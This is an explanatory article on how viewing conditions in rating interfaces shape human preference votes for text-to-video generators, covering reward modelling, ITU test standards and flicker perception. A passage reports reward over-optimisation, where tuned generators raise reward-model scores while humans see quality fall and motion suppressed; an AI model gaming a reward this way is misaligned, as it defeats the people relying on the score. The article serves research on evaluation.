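# Playback and presentation settings when humans compare generated videos

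## What raters are asked to compare, and why viewing conditions matter

A text-to-video generator is a machine-learning model that turns a written description, the prompt, into a short video clip. Developers first train it on a large collection of captioned videos, then usually train it further to bring its clips closer to what people want. Much of this further training relies on pairwise comparison, in which a rater sees two clips and says which is better or, in some cases, calls a tie. Developers also use pairwise comparison afterward to check whether the further training helped.

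Raters may see the two clips side by side or one after the other, once or in a loop, at full size or shrunk to fit a browser window. These choices matter because several common faults of generated video appear only as changes over time, and raters cannot penalise a fault they do not see. No published experiment seems to have varied these conditions on clips from generators tuned with human preferences, so most of the evidence comes from related fields, such as vision science and research on compressed video.

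### How votes reach the generator

Reward tuning trains a video generator further, either to raise a score that stands in for human preference or to match human preference labels directly. *Video Generation Models* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes both methods.

One route runs through a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and a clip and returns a number. Developers fit it to pairs of clips in which a rater has marked the better one. The usual recipe is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that clip A beats clip B depends only on the gap g between their scores:

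P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−g))

If two clips have equal scores, the predicted chance that a rater prefers either one is 50%. A lead of about 1.1 points raises the higher-scoring clip's chance to 75%. After fitting the scores to the recorded votes, the developers adjust the generator so that its clips score higher, usually with a penalty for differing too much from the original generator.

The other route, direct preference optimisation (DPO), needs no separate reward model. It uses each labelled pair to make the generator more likely to produce the preferred clip and less likely to produce the rejected one, relative to a frozen copy of the generator. Most current generators start from random noise and remove it step by step. The probability that such a model produces a particular clip is hard to compute, so DPO instead uses the model's accuracy at these noise-removal steps.

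In *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) sent 16,000 prompts to 12 generators and paired the resulting 108,000 clips into 182,000 comparisons. For each pair, hired annotators recorded "A wins", "tie" or "B wins" separately for visual quality, motion quality and how well the clip matched the prompt. They also scored each clip from 1 to 5, but reward models trained on the pairwise votes were consistently more accurate than those trained on the scores, apparently because people could still tell apart two clips that they had scored the same. The team then combined reward modelling with DPO by using its reward model to relabel the training pairs and running a form of DPO on the new labels. In the final evaluation, two annotators reviewed each sample and a third settled disagreements. Every tuning method started from the same random seeds so that the clips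 would be comparable.

Viewing conditions can therefore affect both training and evaluation. If an interface hides a defect while raters are producing training labels, the reward model gets no evidence against it, and if the final evaluation uses the same interface, the defect can go unnoticed there too. Missed defects can also produce ties. In the extended formula that Liu and colleagues used, two clips with equal scores have a two-in-three chance of a tie, so every recorded tie pulls the two scores together. If a rater answers "tie" because they missed a flicker, that label in effect trains the reward model to score the flickering clip as highly as the steady one.

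A score that stands in for human preference only approximates it, and training exploits the errors. Reward over-optimisation is training past the point where higher scores mean better videos to human viewers; many papers call the result reward hacking. In one variant tested by Liu and colleagues, the tuned generator beat the original on the reward model's motion-quality score for 91% of one set of prompts, but on prompt matching for only 28%. They warn that people can see a marked drop in quality while the reward model keeps giving high scores.

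### The defects and how long they take

*Flicker* is rapid, unwanted change in brightness, colour or texture from frame to frame. For example, the mortar lines of a brick wall shimmer although the camera is still. *VC-Bench* (2026) describes flicker as particularly common in generated video. It happens within a few frames, and at 30 frames per second, three frames last a tenth of a second.

In *morphing*, something visibly deforms or turns into something else. *BrokenVideos* (2025), a dataset of faulty generated clips, gives the example of "a face melting into abstract shapes". Morphing takes a fraction of a second or more, and the frames before and after it may each look normal.

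*Identity drift* is gradual change in the appearance of a person or object that should stay the same. For example, a man walks down a street, and by the last second his jacket has a different collar and his face is a little narrower. Neighbouring frames look alike, so to notice drift, a rater has to watch the whole clip and remember how it began. Clips in the training set of Liu and colleagues lasted three to six seconds.

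*Suppressed motion* means that a video has less movement than the prompt calls for or than the untuned generator would produce. In extreme cases, the picture is nearly still. For example, the prompt asks for a dog running along a beach, but the dog stands in place and only its fur moves. No single moment looks wrong, so raters can notice the defect only by comparing the video with the prompt or with a clip that has more movement.

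Automatic benchmarks measure flicker, subject consistency and movement separately. *VBench++* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) estimates flicker from the average pixel difference between frames that should be static, and consistency of the main subject from the similarity of image features across frames. It also measures how much movement the clips contain, called dynamic degree, because a completely static video can score well on the other temporal measures.

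### Why tuning can remove movement

A measure of frame-to-frame similarity cannot distinguish a clip that moves coherently from one that does not move. In *Motion-Aware Reward Modeling for Instruction-Guided Video Editing*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) repeated frames in AI-edited videos over longer and longer intervals, ending with a frozen picture. Average similarity between frames rose from 0.869 in the originals to 0.919, 0.950 and 1.000. A composite score that included this kind of consistency ranked one of the versions with repeated frames above the original in 97% of cases. Without the consistency component, the figure was still 62%, so frame similarity explains much of this preference but not all of it.

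The same bias appears in training. When Li, Gao and colleagues tuned a video-editing model against the composite, movement fell by 61% while the measured match between picture and text improved. But in a test with another generator and eight source videos, the same composite raised movement by 19%. This suggests that the outcome depends on the generator as well as the score. *CORE* (2026), by Su, Han and colleagues, reports a similar loss, with dynamic degree falling from 68 to 28 as the reward rose.

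A still clip also has fewer chances to show defects, because the generator must draw the same hands and cloth from a new angle with every new pose. *Artifact-Aware Evaluation for High-Quality Video Generation* (Zhu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) supports this indirectly. It presents a defect detector built on the premise that defects concentrate where movement is strongest. Picking frames at the peaks of movement, instead of at even intervals, raised the detector's accuracy from 80.0% to 84.4%.

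Human votes can also favour clips with less motion, since a rater who punishes every visible glitch will tend to pick the calmer clip. Li, Gu and colleagues say they developed one method, DenseDPO, because annotators prefer artefact-free slow-motion clips. But when raters in a trial by Li, Gao and colleagues compared an edited clip with a copy that had some of its motion removed, they overwhelmingly chose the version with its motion intact. The Meituan LongCat Team (2025) reports in *LongCat-Video Technical Report* that tuning its generator with a reward for image quality led to more static clips, and that a separate reward for motion counteracted this.

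### The playback settings

Whoever builds the rating interface chooses some of the settings below, and others are defaults of the web browser's video player.

| Setting | What physically changes for the viewer |
|---|---|
| Side-by-side display | Both clips are on screen together, each in about half the width. The eyes can rest on only one; the other falls in peripheral vision, which resolves less detail. |
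| One-at-a-time display | Each clip can fill the screen and have the rater's full attention. The comparison depends on memory of the earlier clip. |
| In-place switching | Two clips occupy the same screen position and alternate. The eyes stay put, and a difference appears as a change at one spot. |
| Synchronised playback | Two clips start together and stay at the same point in time, so a glance across compares the same moment. Without it, the end of one clip may sit beside the beginning of the other. |
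| Looping | The clip restarts by itself and brief defects come round again. At the join, the last frame jumps straight to the first. |
| Replay | The rater decides whether to watch again, so the number of viewings differs from rater to rater. |
| Viewing time | The rater has more or less time to look before answering. A minimum viewing time is a period during which the interface does not accept an answer. |
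| Frame rate and refresh rate | Frame rate is the number of pictures per second in the video: each stays up for 67 milliseconds at 15 frames per second and 33 at 30. Refresh rate is the number of times per second the screen redraws. If the two do not divide evenly, some pictures stay up longer than others. |
| Playback speed | At half speed each picture stays up twice as long, and every movement looks half as fast. |
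| Resolution | The clip has more or fewer pixels. Shrinking it on screen averages neighbouring pixels and can wipe out fine texture, along with any flicker in that texture. |

Synchronisation helps most with an aligned pair, meaning two clips with nearly the same content and motion at each moment, because a rater can compare them frame by frame. Clips that different generators make from the same prompt are rarely aligned. For example, one may show a dog from the front and the other from behind.

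Generated clips also differ in frame rate and resolution before an interface displays them. LongCat-Video first makes a draft at 480p and 15 frames per second, then refines it to 720p and 30 frames per second, so raters who judged drafts would see different material from raters who judged finished clips. The generators in Liu and colleagues' training set produced video at resolutions from 384 × 672 to 768 × 1408 pixels, and every pair came from two different generators. An interface that shows two clips of different resolutions at the same size has to rescale at least one of them.

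The viewer's surroundings may matter too. Zhu, Amirpour and colleagues (2026), in *Is there a relationship between Mean Opinion Score and Just Noticeable Difference?*, had 20 people in ten households rate compressed video on 55-inch televisions at home. Members of the same household showed similar bias and inconsistency in their ratings, while people who owned the same television model in different homes did not. Viewing conditions could explain this, but people who live together, often couples in this study, may also be alike.

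### What a vote records

Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk (2017), in *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments*, argue for pairwise comparison over direct scoring. The task is simple enough for non-experts, it usually detects smaller differences, and raters don't have to agree on what "4 out of 5" means. They advise against offering a tie option, mainly because ties complicate the analysis. Without one, a rater who sees no difference has to guess.

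If raters who miss a defect guess, the split of votes can be calculated from the detection rate, which is the share of viewings in which a rater notices a defect that is present. Suppose two clips are identical except that one flickers, and everyone who notices the flicker votes against it while the rest guess. With a detection rate of d, the steady clip wins d + (1 − d)/2 of the votes, or 75% if half of the viewers notice. The difference at which half of viewers detect which item is better is called the just noticeable difference (JND). *Evaluation of Objective Image Quality Metrics for High-Fidelity Image Compression* (2025) uses the same equivalence between 50% detection and 75% correct choices for still images.

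When raters detect the flicker 20% of the time, the steady clip wins 60% of votes, which corresponds to a reward model score gap of about 0.4 under the Bradley–Terry formula. When they detect it 80% of the time, the steady clip wins 90% of votes and the gap is about 2.2. An interface change that raised detection from 20% to 80% would therefore make the fitted penalty for flicker more than five times as large with the same clips.

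The assumptions behind this arithmetic hold well for compressed copies of one video but badly for generated clips, which differ in many ways at once. Suppose one clip flickers but shows the dog running, while the other is steady but the dog barely moves. A rater who votes for the running dog may not have noticed the flicker, may have noticed it without minding, or may have minded it but cared more about the running. Longer viewing could change the vote of a rater who missed the flicker, but it would probably have little effect on one who saw it and still preferred the running dog.

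Zhu, Amirpour and colleagues used a standard five-point scale that separates noticing a defect from being annoyed by it, where 5 means "imperceptible", 4 means "perceptible but not annoying", and 3 down to 1 mean increasing annoyance. Averaging the ratings obscures that distinction. A mean of 4.5 can come from half the viewers noticing a defect that bothers none of them, or from one viewer in eight finding it very annoying. Averages can also hide real differences. The study included copies compressed enough that a quarter of viewers in earlier tests could tell them from the original, but the ratings showed a statistically significant difference for only 11% of the source videos.

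Raters differ in how they weigh a video's qualities. Huang and colleagues observe that some people care most about the absence of flicker and others about fidelity to the prompt. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk point out that votes can even become circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, because a different quality decides each comparison. They therefore report their results in units of "just objectionable difference". A difference of one unit means that 75% of observers chose one item as better, but it does not imply that the other 25% saw no difference.

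Some researchers avoid weighing altogether by asking about defects directly. Zhu, Zhu and colleagues had raters mark each of ten kinds of defect, including flicker and object deformation, as present or absent in a clip. For *GeneVA* (2025), another dataset of labelled defects, raters had to watch each clip to the end before marking anything and could report at most five defects, a limit meant to favour those that viewers would be most likely to notice. Such labels reflect what raters notice more directly than a preference vote does. They still do not give a detection rate, because they do not record defects that every rater misses. To measure that rate, an experimenter has to put the defect into the clip.

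## What standards recommend and what published studies report

Readers need to know how videos were shown to raters to interpret the raters' votes. Researchers who evaluate generated video seldom report this, although engineers who test broadcast and streaming video have had written procedures for showing videos to raters since long before generated video existed.

### How often papers describe the interface

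*Rethinking Human Evaluation Protocol for Text-to-Video Models* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) reviews 89 papers on video generation published since 2016. Of these, 44 used only automatic measures. In nearly 70% of the other 45, raters chose the best of two or more clips, and in 17 they rated clips on a three- or five-point scale. Only nine papers include details of the rating interface, so at least 36 of the 45 human evaluations do not describe how the clips appeared to raters. No team shared the code for its interface.

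These counts are out of date because the field has grown a great deal since 2024, but they show its early practices. Most teams either rescaled the clips or left them unchanged. A few made clips from different generators look more alike by cropping them, adding watermarks or sampling frames. Sampling can remove the defects that viewers would otherwise see. For example, if a clip alternates between bright and dark frames, keeping every second frame removes the flicker.

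Zhang and colleagues also ran an evaluation with 2,000 pairs of clips from five generators and six questions about each pair. They measured agreement between raters with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. On the question about consistency and flicker, agreement between crowd workers and laboratory recruits was 0.13 when the recruits were untrained and 0.34 when they had studied written guidance and worked examples. On motion quality, it rose from 0.09 to 0.34. Training alone changed how people voted on faults that playback settings might hide, so a fair test of two interfaces has to keep the instructions the same.

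Even 0.34 is modest agreement, and alpha cannot show whether raters missed the flicker or disagreed about how much it mattered. On the motion question, raters had to consider in a single vote both whether movement was fluid and whether there was enough of it. A nearly still clip could move fluidly but too little, and the vote would not show which criterion decided the rater's choice.

The evaluation allowed ties, and the team analysed them with the Rao–Kupper model, an extension of the Bradley–Terry model. If two generators have strengths p and q, then

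P(first beats second) = p / (p + θq)

where θ is a tolerance of at least 1, and the probability left over after both possible wins is the chance of a tie. For two equally strong generators, that chance is (θ − 1)/(θ + 1). It is zero when θ is 1, a third when θ is 2, and two thirds when θ is 5, which matches the tie rate in Liu and colleagues' formula. When researchers estimate θ from the votes, anything that produces ties will raise it. Clips that really are equally good will do so, and so will an interface that makes their differences hard to see. A published value of θ therefore means little without a description of the display.

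### The ITU's methods for comparing clips

The main standard for tests of streaming and other multimedia video is P.910, from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU). The edition in force is ITU's *Subjective video quality assessment methods for multimedia applications* (2026), which ITU approved on 29 July 2026 and lists as prepublished. Only people with an ITU TIES account can read it. The previous edition, ITU's *Subjective video quality assessment methods for multimedia applications* (2023), is free to download, but ITU marks it as superseded, so anyone citing a clause from it should check the new text.

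The 2023 edition of P.910 combined older and newer methods. According to *History of ITU-T Rec. P.910 and P.913* (Pinson, 2025), the older methods dated from the time of cathode-ray televisions and were obsolete by 2014. ITU put newer methods for digital monitors and mobile devices into a separate standard, P.913, partly for fear that voting members would block them from P.910. Once experts trusted the newer methods, ITU merged the two standards and discontinued P.913.

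Under P.910, a viewer can rate one clip alone, rate a processed clip against its original, or rate the second of two clips against the first on a seven-step scale from "much worse" to "much better". In pair comparison, the viewer chooses between two clips without using a scale. These terms have changed meaning, so readers may need to check which method a study means. *A New Subjective Audiovisual & Video Quality Testing Recommendation* (Pinson and Janowski, 2014) uses "pair comparison" as another name for the seven-step scale.

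Testers use comparisons when differences are small. According to Fora Soft, a video software company that quotes the 2023 edition at length, ratings of single clips by 24 viewers rarely resolve differences smaller than 0.5 points on the five-point scale, and with 15 viewers the limit is 0.7 points. Viewers who see a clip alone can also miss impairments that are easy to spot beside the original.

The drawback of comparing clips in pairs is the time it takes. Comparing N items in every combination takes N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so the five generators in Zhang and colleagues' evaluation needed ten pairs for every prompt. Fora Soft describes a 2025 project at the University of Texas at Austin in which software chose the most informative pairs, and each viewer still judged 160 of them in about an hour, or about one every 22 seconds. The time required gives researchers a reason to show both clips at once.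 If clips last five seconds, showing 2,000 pairs once takes 5.6 hours when the clips play in turn and 2.8 hours when they play together.

### Side-by-side display and repeated viewing

In the 2023 edition, ITU lists side-by-side and split-screen display among the "acceptable changes" to two rating methods, the one that compares a clip with its original and the one with the seven-step scale. Both methods normally show one clip after the other. Pinson and Janowski explain that P.913 called a change acceptable when earlier studies had shown it to be reliable. Those studies used processed copies of ordinary footage, and split screen suits generated clips less well than side-by-side display does. A split screen shows part of one version next to the matching part of the other, so the two clips need to be aligned. Clips from different generators may show different subjects or place them differently,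 so the parts may not match.

The ITU treats playing the original and the processed clip more than once as an acceptable change, but lists a "watch again" option, which lets viewers decide whether to replay a clip, under "controversial changes". The same heading covers adding steps to a rating scale, which Pinson and Janowski describe as discouraged but allowed under P.913. A fixed repeat gives every viewer the same exposure, whereas with an optional one a careful rater may watch a clip four times and a hurried rater once, and their votes count equally.

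Yet free replay is central to SAMVIQ (subjective assessment of multimedia video quality), another method in the same standard. A computer interface offers several versions of the same source clip. The viewer plays them in any order, as often as they like, and scores each on a continuous scale. Pinson and Janowski say the purpose is to let viewers adjust the scores relative to one another, whereas the single-clip method is meant to focus them on one clip in isolation. That may be why replay suits SAMVIQ better than the single-clip method.

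SAMVIQ needs fewer viewers than rating single clips for the same precision, but each viewer takes longer. The Institute for Telecommunication Sciences, a US government laboratory, summarises studies that used both methods on the same videos. The scores correlated at between 0.90 and 0.97, and 15 viewers using SAMVIQ were as precise as more than 22 rating single clips. But SAMVIQ took about twice as long for the same number of clips, because people replayed them and changed their scores. Fifteen SAMVIQ viewers therefore take about as much time as 30 viewers rating single clips, which is more than the 22 or so needed for the same precision. SAMVIQ could still be worthwhile where good raters are scarce.

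A team could adapt SAMVIQ to generated video by putting five generators' clips for the same prompt on one screen instead of showing them as ten separate pairs. But viewers would have no original video to use as an anchor, and the team would need to convert the scores before using them in place of pairwise votes in training.

### Fixed timings in broadcast tests

ITU's standard for broadcast television, BT.500, sets out viewing times in more detail. The entries in the table below follow the 2023 edition (ITU, 2023), except the one for SAMVIQ, which follows Pinson and Janowski and the Institute for Telecommunication Sciences. The first two rows are forms of the double-stimulus impairment scale, in which viewers rate how degraded a copy is. The next two are forms of the double-stimulus continuous quality scale, in which viewers rate the original and the copy without knowing which is which.

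| Method | What viewers see | Repetition | When they vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impairment scale, variant I | The original for 10 seconds, grey for 3, the copy for 10 | None | Only in the grey interval of 5 to 11 seconds that follows |
| Impairment scale, variant II | The same material | Both clips twice | Only in the final grey interval |
| Continuous quality scale, variant I | One viewer switches between the two clips on one screen | As often as the viewer wants, typically two or three times for up to 10 seconds | Once the viewer has settled on an opinion |
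| Continuous quality scale, variant II | A group sees the two clips in turn | At least one showing to form an opinion, then at least one more | During the later showings |
| SAMVIQ | A menu of versions of one source clip | As often as the viewer wants | At any point, with the option of revising |

The impairment scale effectively sets a minimum viewing time. Under variant I, viewers can't vote until 23 seconds have passed, and the experimenter asks them to watch both clips throughout. ITU suggests the double showing when viewers have to detect very small impairments or when the material moves. For moving pictures whose faults vary over time, it suggests that groups using the continuous scale see a 10-second sequence twice and vote during the second showing. Flicker, morphing and identity drift all vary over time, so this is the closest the standards come to a recommendation for generated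 video. A rater who sees two five-second clips side by side once, and can answer immediately, gets far less viewing time.

ITU reports that extending each showing beyond 10 seconds does not improve viewers' ability to grade the sequences. This comes from experience with broadcast material, and it may not apply to a slow change in a face over a long generated clip.

In the first variant of the continuous scale, both signals feed the same display, so the switch replaces one clip with the other in place. Like a split screen, this method depends on the two clips having the same content, because otherwise the whole picture changes at every switch.

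The ITU standard also reports that the other clips in a session can affect how viewers rate a clip. Four laboratories tested this using one set of mostly weak impairments and another of mostly strong ones. They found no effect with the continuous scale, but they did find one with the impairment scale and a comparison method. Viewers could rate a clip lower after seeing mostly weak impairments than after seeing mostly strong ones. In an evaluation of generated video, viewers might therefore rate a clip with mild flicker lower among polished clips than among badly broken ones, even with identical playback. ITU does not recommend any one method over the rest and suggests that using several may be wiser.

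### Viewing distance and what testers must report

Standards express viewing distance in picture heights because how large a picture looks depends on both its size and its distance from the viewer. If a rater sits 60 centimetres from a monitor that is 30 centimetres high, a full-screen clip is two picture heights away. If two clips are shown side by side at half the width, each is only 15 centimetres high, so at the same distance it is four picture heights away and its details look half as large. Reporting the distance in centimetres or the monitor size alone would not show this difference.

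The 2023 edition of P.910 has a full chapter on what testers must report, covering the test design, the testing itself and the data analysis. P.913 had already made such reporting compulsory. Pinson and Janowski list what a report on the environment should include:

- a photograph of the surroundings, and whether they were controlled or public
- the noise level, and the lighting in lux
- the viewing distance in picture heights
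- the type and size of the monitor
- the type of audio system and where the speakers stood

BT.500 includes a standard file format for exchanging results, with fields for the display's size and model and each observer's viewing distance.

Pinson and Janowski say that most aspects of the viewing environment have minimal effect on average quality ratings for consumer devices, which is why P.913 gives testers so much freedom. A distracting place makes ratings less accurate, but testers can compensate by using more viewers, with at least 24 in a controlled room and 35 in a public one. If the same held for generated video, developers could ignore the raters' surroundings and hire more raters.

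The argument is good for conditions in the room but weaker for layout, looping and replay, which are part of the test procedure. Adding viewers reduces random error in the average, but it cannot reveal a fault that the display hides from everyone. If a browser shrinks every clip until a shimmering texture looks smooth and grey, raters will miss the shimmer no matter how many of them there are. The average rating of overall quality can also stay the same while the detection rate for one particular defect changes a lot.

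Some mobile devices can play only highly compressed video, and P.913 allows testers to use these devices when there is no alternative. Pinson and Janowski caution that the impairments from playback mix with those under test, and that the analysis must account for this. The same problem arises when a rating website recompresses generated clips before they reach the browser.

### Where generated clips do not fit the procedures

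These standards assume that the compared clips are copies of the same source, which is available as a reference. Clips from different generators are rarely aligned and have no original.

Pinson and Janowski advise testers to keep brief impairments out of the first and last second of a clip, where viewers may not perceive them as impairments. Testers can do this when they add the impairments themselves, but developers who collect clips from a generator cannot choose when a defect such as a deformed hand will appear. The clips in Liu and colleagues' training set lasted three to six seconds, so the first and last seconds together make up between a third and two thirds of each clip. If defects are hard to judge in those seconds, raters who see such a clip once have only the middle one to four seconds to catch a brief one.

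ITU's method of extending short sequences to 10 seconds is hard to apply to generated video. ITU lets testers join several sequences and run alternate ones backwards to avoid a jump at the joins, provided they reverse the source before passing it through the system under test, so that faults still unfold in a natural order. Generated video has no source to reverse. Reversing the finished clip would show, for example, a man walking backwards or a melting face reassembling itself, and raters might mark the generator down for either. Ordinary looping avoids reversed motion but brings back the jump.

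When a picture freezes in a streaming test, one viewer may think the video is loading and another may think the test equipment is faulty. Pinson and Janowski recommend careful instructions so that viewers do not react differently for that reason. It seems possible that raters would also mistake suppressed motion in a generated clip for a stalled video player. They might then reload the page or excuse the clip, when the developer needs to know about the lack of movement.

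### What evaluations of generated video disclose

The settings that researchers publish tend to cover how the clips were prepared or a rule for the rater. *AIGV-Assessor* (2024), which measures the quality of generated video, cropped clips to 512 × 512 pixels and let raters replay them freely. *TempoControl* (2025), which is about controlling when things happen in a generated clip, reported that raters found timing differences of one to two seconds hard to judge. The table lists these alongside the evaluations already described. It includes only settings that the researchers disclosed, so it does not fully describe any interface.

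| Evaluation | Disclosed setting or difficulty | Likely effect on the votes |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | All clips scaled to the same height; ties allowed | Removes differences in height, but resampling can soften or erase fine flicker |
| Liu and colleagues | Clips of mixed resolution from 12 generators; ties allowed | Raters may reward sharpness that comes from resolution, and a missed fault can become a tie |
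| *AIGV-Assessor* | Clips cropped to 512 × 512 pixels; free replay | Faults outside the crop disappear, and exposure differs between raters |
| *GeneVA* | Raters must watch to the end before marking defects | Every rater sees the whole clip at least once |
| *TempoControl* | Differences of one to two seconds in timing hard to judge | Votes on timing may be close to guesses even when the difference is real |

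The scaling in the first row can work in either direction. Clips in Liu and colleagues' training set range from 384 to 768 pixels high. If the interface shows the shortest and tallest clips at 384, the taller one loses about three quarters of its pixels, and perhaps its flicker. If it shows both at 768, the shorter one looks soft. Both choices are valid, but they favour different generators, and a reader who knows only that the heights matched cannot tell which generator benefited.

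The *TempoControl* result shows that a one-second fault can be hard to judge, even though it lasts ten times as long as a three-frame flicker at 30 frames per second. Judging when an event happened is a different task from noticing a flash, because the rater has to keep track of time while watching and then compare the timing with the prompt or another clip. Synchronised playback might help, because the rater could see one event happen before the other.

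Missing details about the interface also make win rates hard to interpret. Suppose a developer tunes a generator to remove flicker, and raters choose the tuned clip 60% of the time. Assume as before that the clips match in every other way, and that raters who miss the flicker guess. If tuning removed flicker from a fraction f of the clips, and raters detect it at rate d when it is there, the tuned generator's share of the votes is

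1/2 + (f × d)/2

If a developer's tuning removes flicker from 40% of the clips and raters use an interface where they notice flicker half the time, the tuned model gets a 60% win rate. Another developer whose tuning removes flicker from every clip would publish the same result if raters used an interface where they notice it only one time in five, even though the first developer still has a lot of flicker to remove and the second has none.

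The same arithmetic makes it risky to compare win rates across papers. A rise from 55% in one study to 65% in the next could come from a better generator or from showing the videos at a larger size. A tie, or a 50% result, also does not by itself show that two generators are equally good, because the interface may have hidden the flicker in both clips. Researchers could check for this by adding flicker to a few clips and reporting how often raters noticed it.

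## Vision experiments on flicker, gradual change and motion

A rater can miss a defect because the eye cannot register it, or because nothing draws attention to it. Vision scientists have measured both failures, mostly with flickering lights, altered photographs and moving dots. None of the experiments in this section used generated video, so applying their results to generated clips is an inference.

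### How visible flicker is

A flicker's contrast is how far its brightness rises above the average, divided by that average. A patch that swings between 99 and 101 units of brightness has a contrast of 1%. If that is the lowest contrast an observer can reliably detect, their sensitivity is 1 divided by 0.01, or 100. The temporal contrast sensitivity function describes how sensitivity varies with the flicker's frequency in hertz (Hz), the number of full bright-dark cycles per second.

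People are most sensitive to flicker at middling frequencies. *elaTCSF* (Cai, Bozorgian and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 people on a 55-inch television whose brightness shifted slightly whenever its refresh rate switched between 30 and 120 Hz. Each trial had one interval with the switching and one without, and observers had to pick the one that flickered. The threshold was the contrast at which they chose correctly 75% of the time. The lit area ranged from a disc half a degree across to the whole screen, 63 degrees wide. (At a distance of 60 centimetres, one degree covers about a centimetre.) Sensitivity peaked at around 8 Hz for every size. At higher frequencies it dropped steeply for small discs and much more gently for large areas.

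The screen in that experiment was dim, at about 4 candelas per square metre (cd/m²) or less, whereas a desktop monitor can easily reach 100. Brighter light moves the peak to higher frequencies. *On the Failure to Detect Changes in Scenes Across Brief Interruptions* (Rensink, O'Regan and Clark, 2000) cites a peak of about 20 Hz at high brightness. On an ordinary monitor, the most visible flicker may therefore be somewhat faster than 8 Hz.

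Even a light that switches fully on and off looks steady if it flickers fast enough. Vision scientists call this fusion, and they call the frequency at which it begins the critical flicker frequency. This frequency ranged from about 8 Hz to 94 Hz in the four sets of fusion measurements that Cai and colleagues gathered from earlier research, depending on the light's brightness, size and position in the visual field. For a disc one degree across, at 10 to 8,000 cd/m², it ranged from 32 to 51 Hz.

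Fusion frequency rises linearly with the logarithm of the light reaching the retina, a relationship known as the Ferry–Porter law. Earlier experiments had confirmed the law over a wide range of light levels, according to *Peripheral Flicker Fusion at High Luminance* (Fernandez-Alonso, Innes and Read, 2023). In *The pattern of retinal ganglion cell dysfunction in Leber hereditary optic neuropathy*, the fusion frequency of people with normal sight rose by 9.2 Hz for each tenfold increase in light, then levelled off near 40 Hz. At that rate, a rater whose monitor is four times as bright as another's could see flicker at frequencies about 5.5 Hz higher.

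Flicker is easier to see when it covers a larger area. Cai and colleagues model this by combining the chances of detection across the whole area. If every part of the area were equally sensitive, sensitivity would grow with the area raised to the power 1/3.8. Side-by-side display often roughly halves a clip's width and height, which would leave a quarter of its area and about 69% of the sensitivity to flicker that fills the frame.

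Researchers have disagreed for 120 years about whether people see flicker better out of the corner of the eye. In two of the data sets that Cai and colleagues used, fusion frequency (the rate at which flicker starts to look steady) was highest 10 to 30 degrees from the centre of gaze. In another, it was higher at the centre than at 10 or 20 degrees, and Cai and colleagues could not explain the conflict. Fusion frequency seems more likely to peak away from the centre when the flicker is large, bright and high-contrast.

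Their model accounts for much of this pattern by assuming that overall sensitivity falls with distance from the centre of gaze, but less so for fast flicker. With their fitted values and a brightness of 100 cd/m², sensitivity to a small patch 10 degrees from the centre is 44% of its central value at 8 Hz but about 95% at 30 Hz. If a rater looks at one of two clips side by side, slow flicker in the other should therefore be much harder to see, while very fast flicker might be nearly as visible as when viewed directly.

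These figures apply to plain, evenly lit areas. The model leaves out fine spatial detail, so it cannot predict how visible shimmer in brickwork or hair would be.

### From frame rate to flicker

If a defect makes a patch alternate between bright and dark every frame, a full cycle takes two frames, so the patch flickers at half the frame rate. This is the fastest flicker a clip can contain. It is 4 Hz at 8 frames per second, 8 Hz at 16, 12 Hz at 24 and 30 Hz at 60. Half-speed playback halves these frequencies.

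The display industry's measurement standard includes a formula for sensitivity at a given frequency f, which Cai and colleagues reproduce:

S(f) = 148.7 × | (1 + 2πifτ)^(−15) − 0.882 × (1 + 2πif × 1.834τ)^(−16) |

Here i is the square root of −1 and τ is 0.00267 seconds. The two terms resemble a fast response to light and a slower one that opposes it. At low frequencies they largely cancel, and at high frequencies both fade, so sensitivity is highest in between. The constants come from measurements published in 1958, and the formula leaves out brightness, size and position in the visual field. The table gives the threshold contrast, 1/S, for a patch that alternates every frame.

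| Frame rate | Flicker at normal speed | Contrast needed to see it | Flicker at half speed | Contrast needed to see it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 Hz | 0.82% | 2 Hz | 1.5% |
| 16 | 8 Hz | 0.58% | 4 Hz | 0.82% |
| 24 | 12 Hz | 0.65% | 6 Hz | 0.63% |
| 30 | 15 Hz | 0.82% | 7.5 Hz | 0.59% |
| 60 | 30 Hz | 3.7% | 15 Hz | 0.82% |

Slowing playback therefore makes this kind of flicker harder to see at 8 and 16 frames per second, makes little difference at 24, and makes it easier to see at 30. The improvement is largest at 60 frames per second, where flicker at half speed is visible at less than a quarter of the contrast needed at full speed. On a bright monitor, sensitivity peaks at a higher frequency, so slowing a 24-frame-per-second clip could also make flicker harder to see.

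Suppose a patch of sky is 4% brighter in every second frame, which is a contrast of about 2%. According to the formula, a rater could see the flicker at 24 frames per second but not at 60, unless someone slowed the clip down. If the difference were 10%, the contrast would be 4.8%, and the flicker would be visible at every speed in the table.

The formula describes light that rises and falls smoothly, but video frames switch abruptly, which adds higher frequencies to the flicker. A slow alternation at 2 or 4 Hz is therefore probably easier to see than the table suggests. Flicker in generated videos is also often irregular. For example, a texture that changes at random from frame to frame contains many frequencies, up to half the frame rate, so even at 60 frames per second some of its flicker would fall in the range where people are most sensitive.

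### Changes hidden by an interruption

Observers in flicker experiments know what to look for and where it will appear. People who don't know this can miss much larger changes, a failure psychologists call change blindness.

Rensink, O'Regan and Clark (1997), in *To See or Not to See*, showed people 48 photographs of everyday scenes. Each photograph alternated with a copy in which one object had vanished, moved or changed colour. Each picture appeared for 240 milliseconds, followed by a blank grey screen for 80 milliseconds. Each version was shown twice before the switch to the other. Ten observers took part in each experiment. They knew what types of change to expect and pressed a key when they saw the change.

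The team had earlier asked five other people to describe the scenes. Observers took 4.7 seconds on average to find a change when at least three of the five had mentioned the item that changed, and 10.9 seconds when none had. Some changes took more than 50 seconds to find. Without the blanks, observers found the changes in 0.9 seconds. This is why image-quality researchers alternate two versions of a picture in the same place to expose small differences.

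The objects themselves were easy to see. Naming the changing part of the scene beforehand helped observers find the change much faster, even with the blanks in place. Rensink and colleagues argue that a sudden change normally produces a local motion signal that draws attention to it. A blank masks that signal by making the whole picture change at once, so observers have to search the scene piece by piece.

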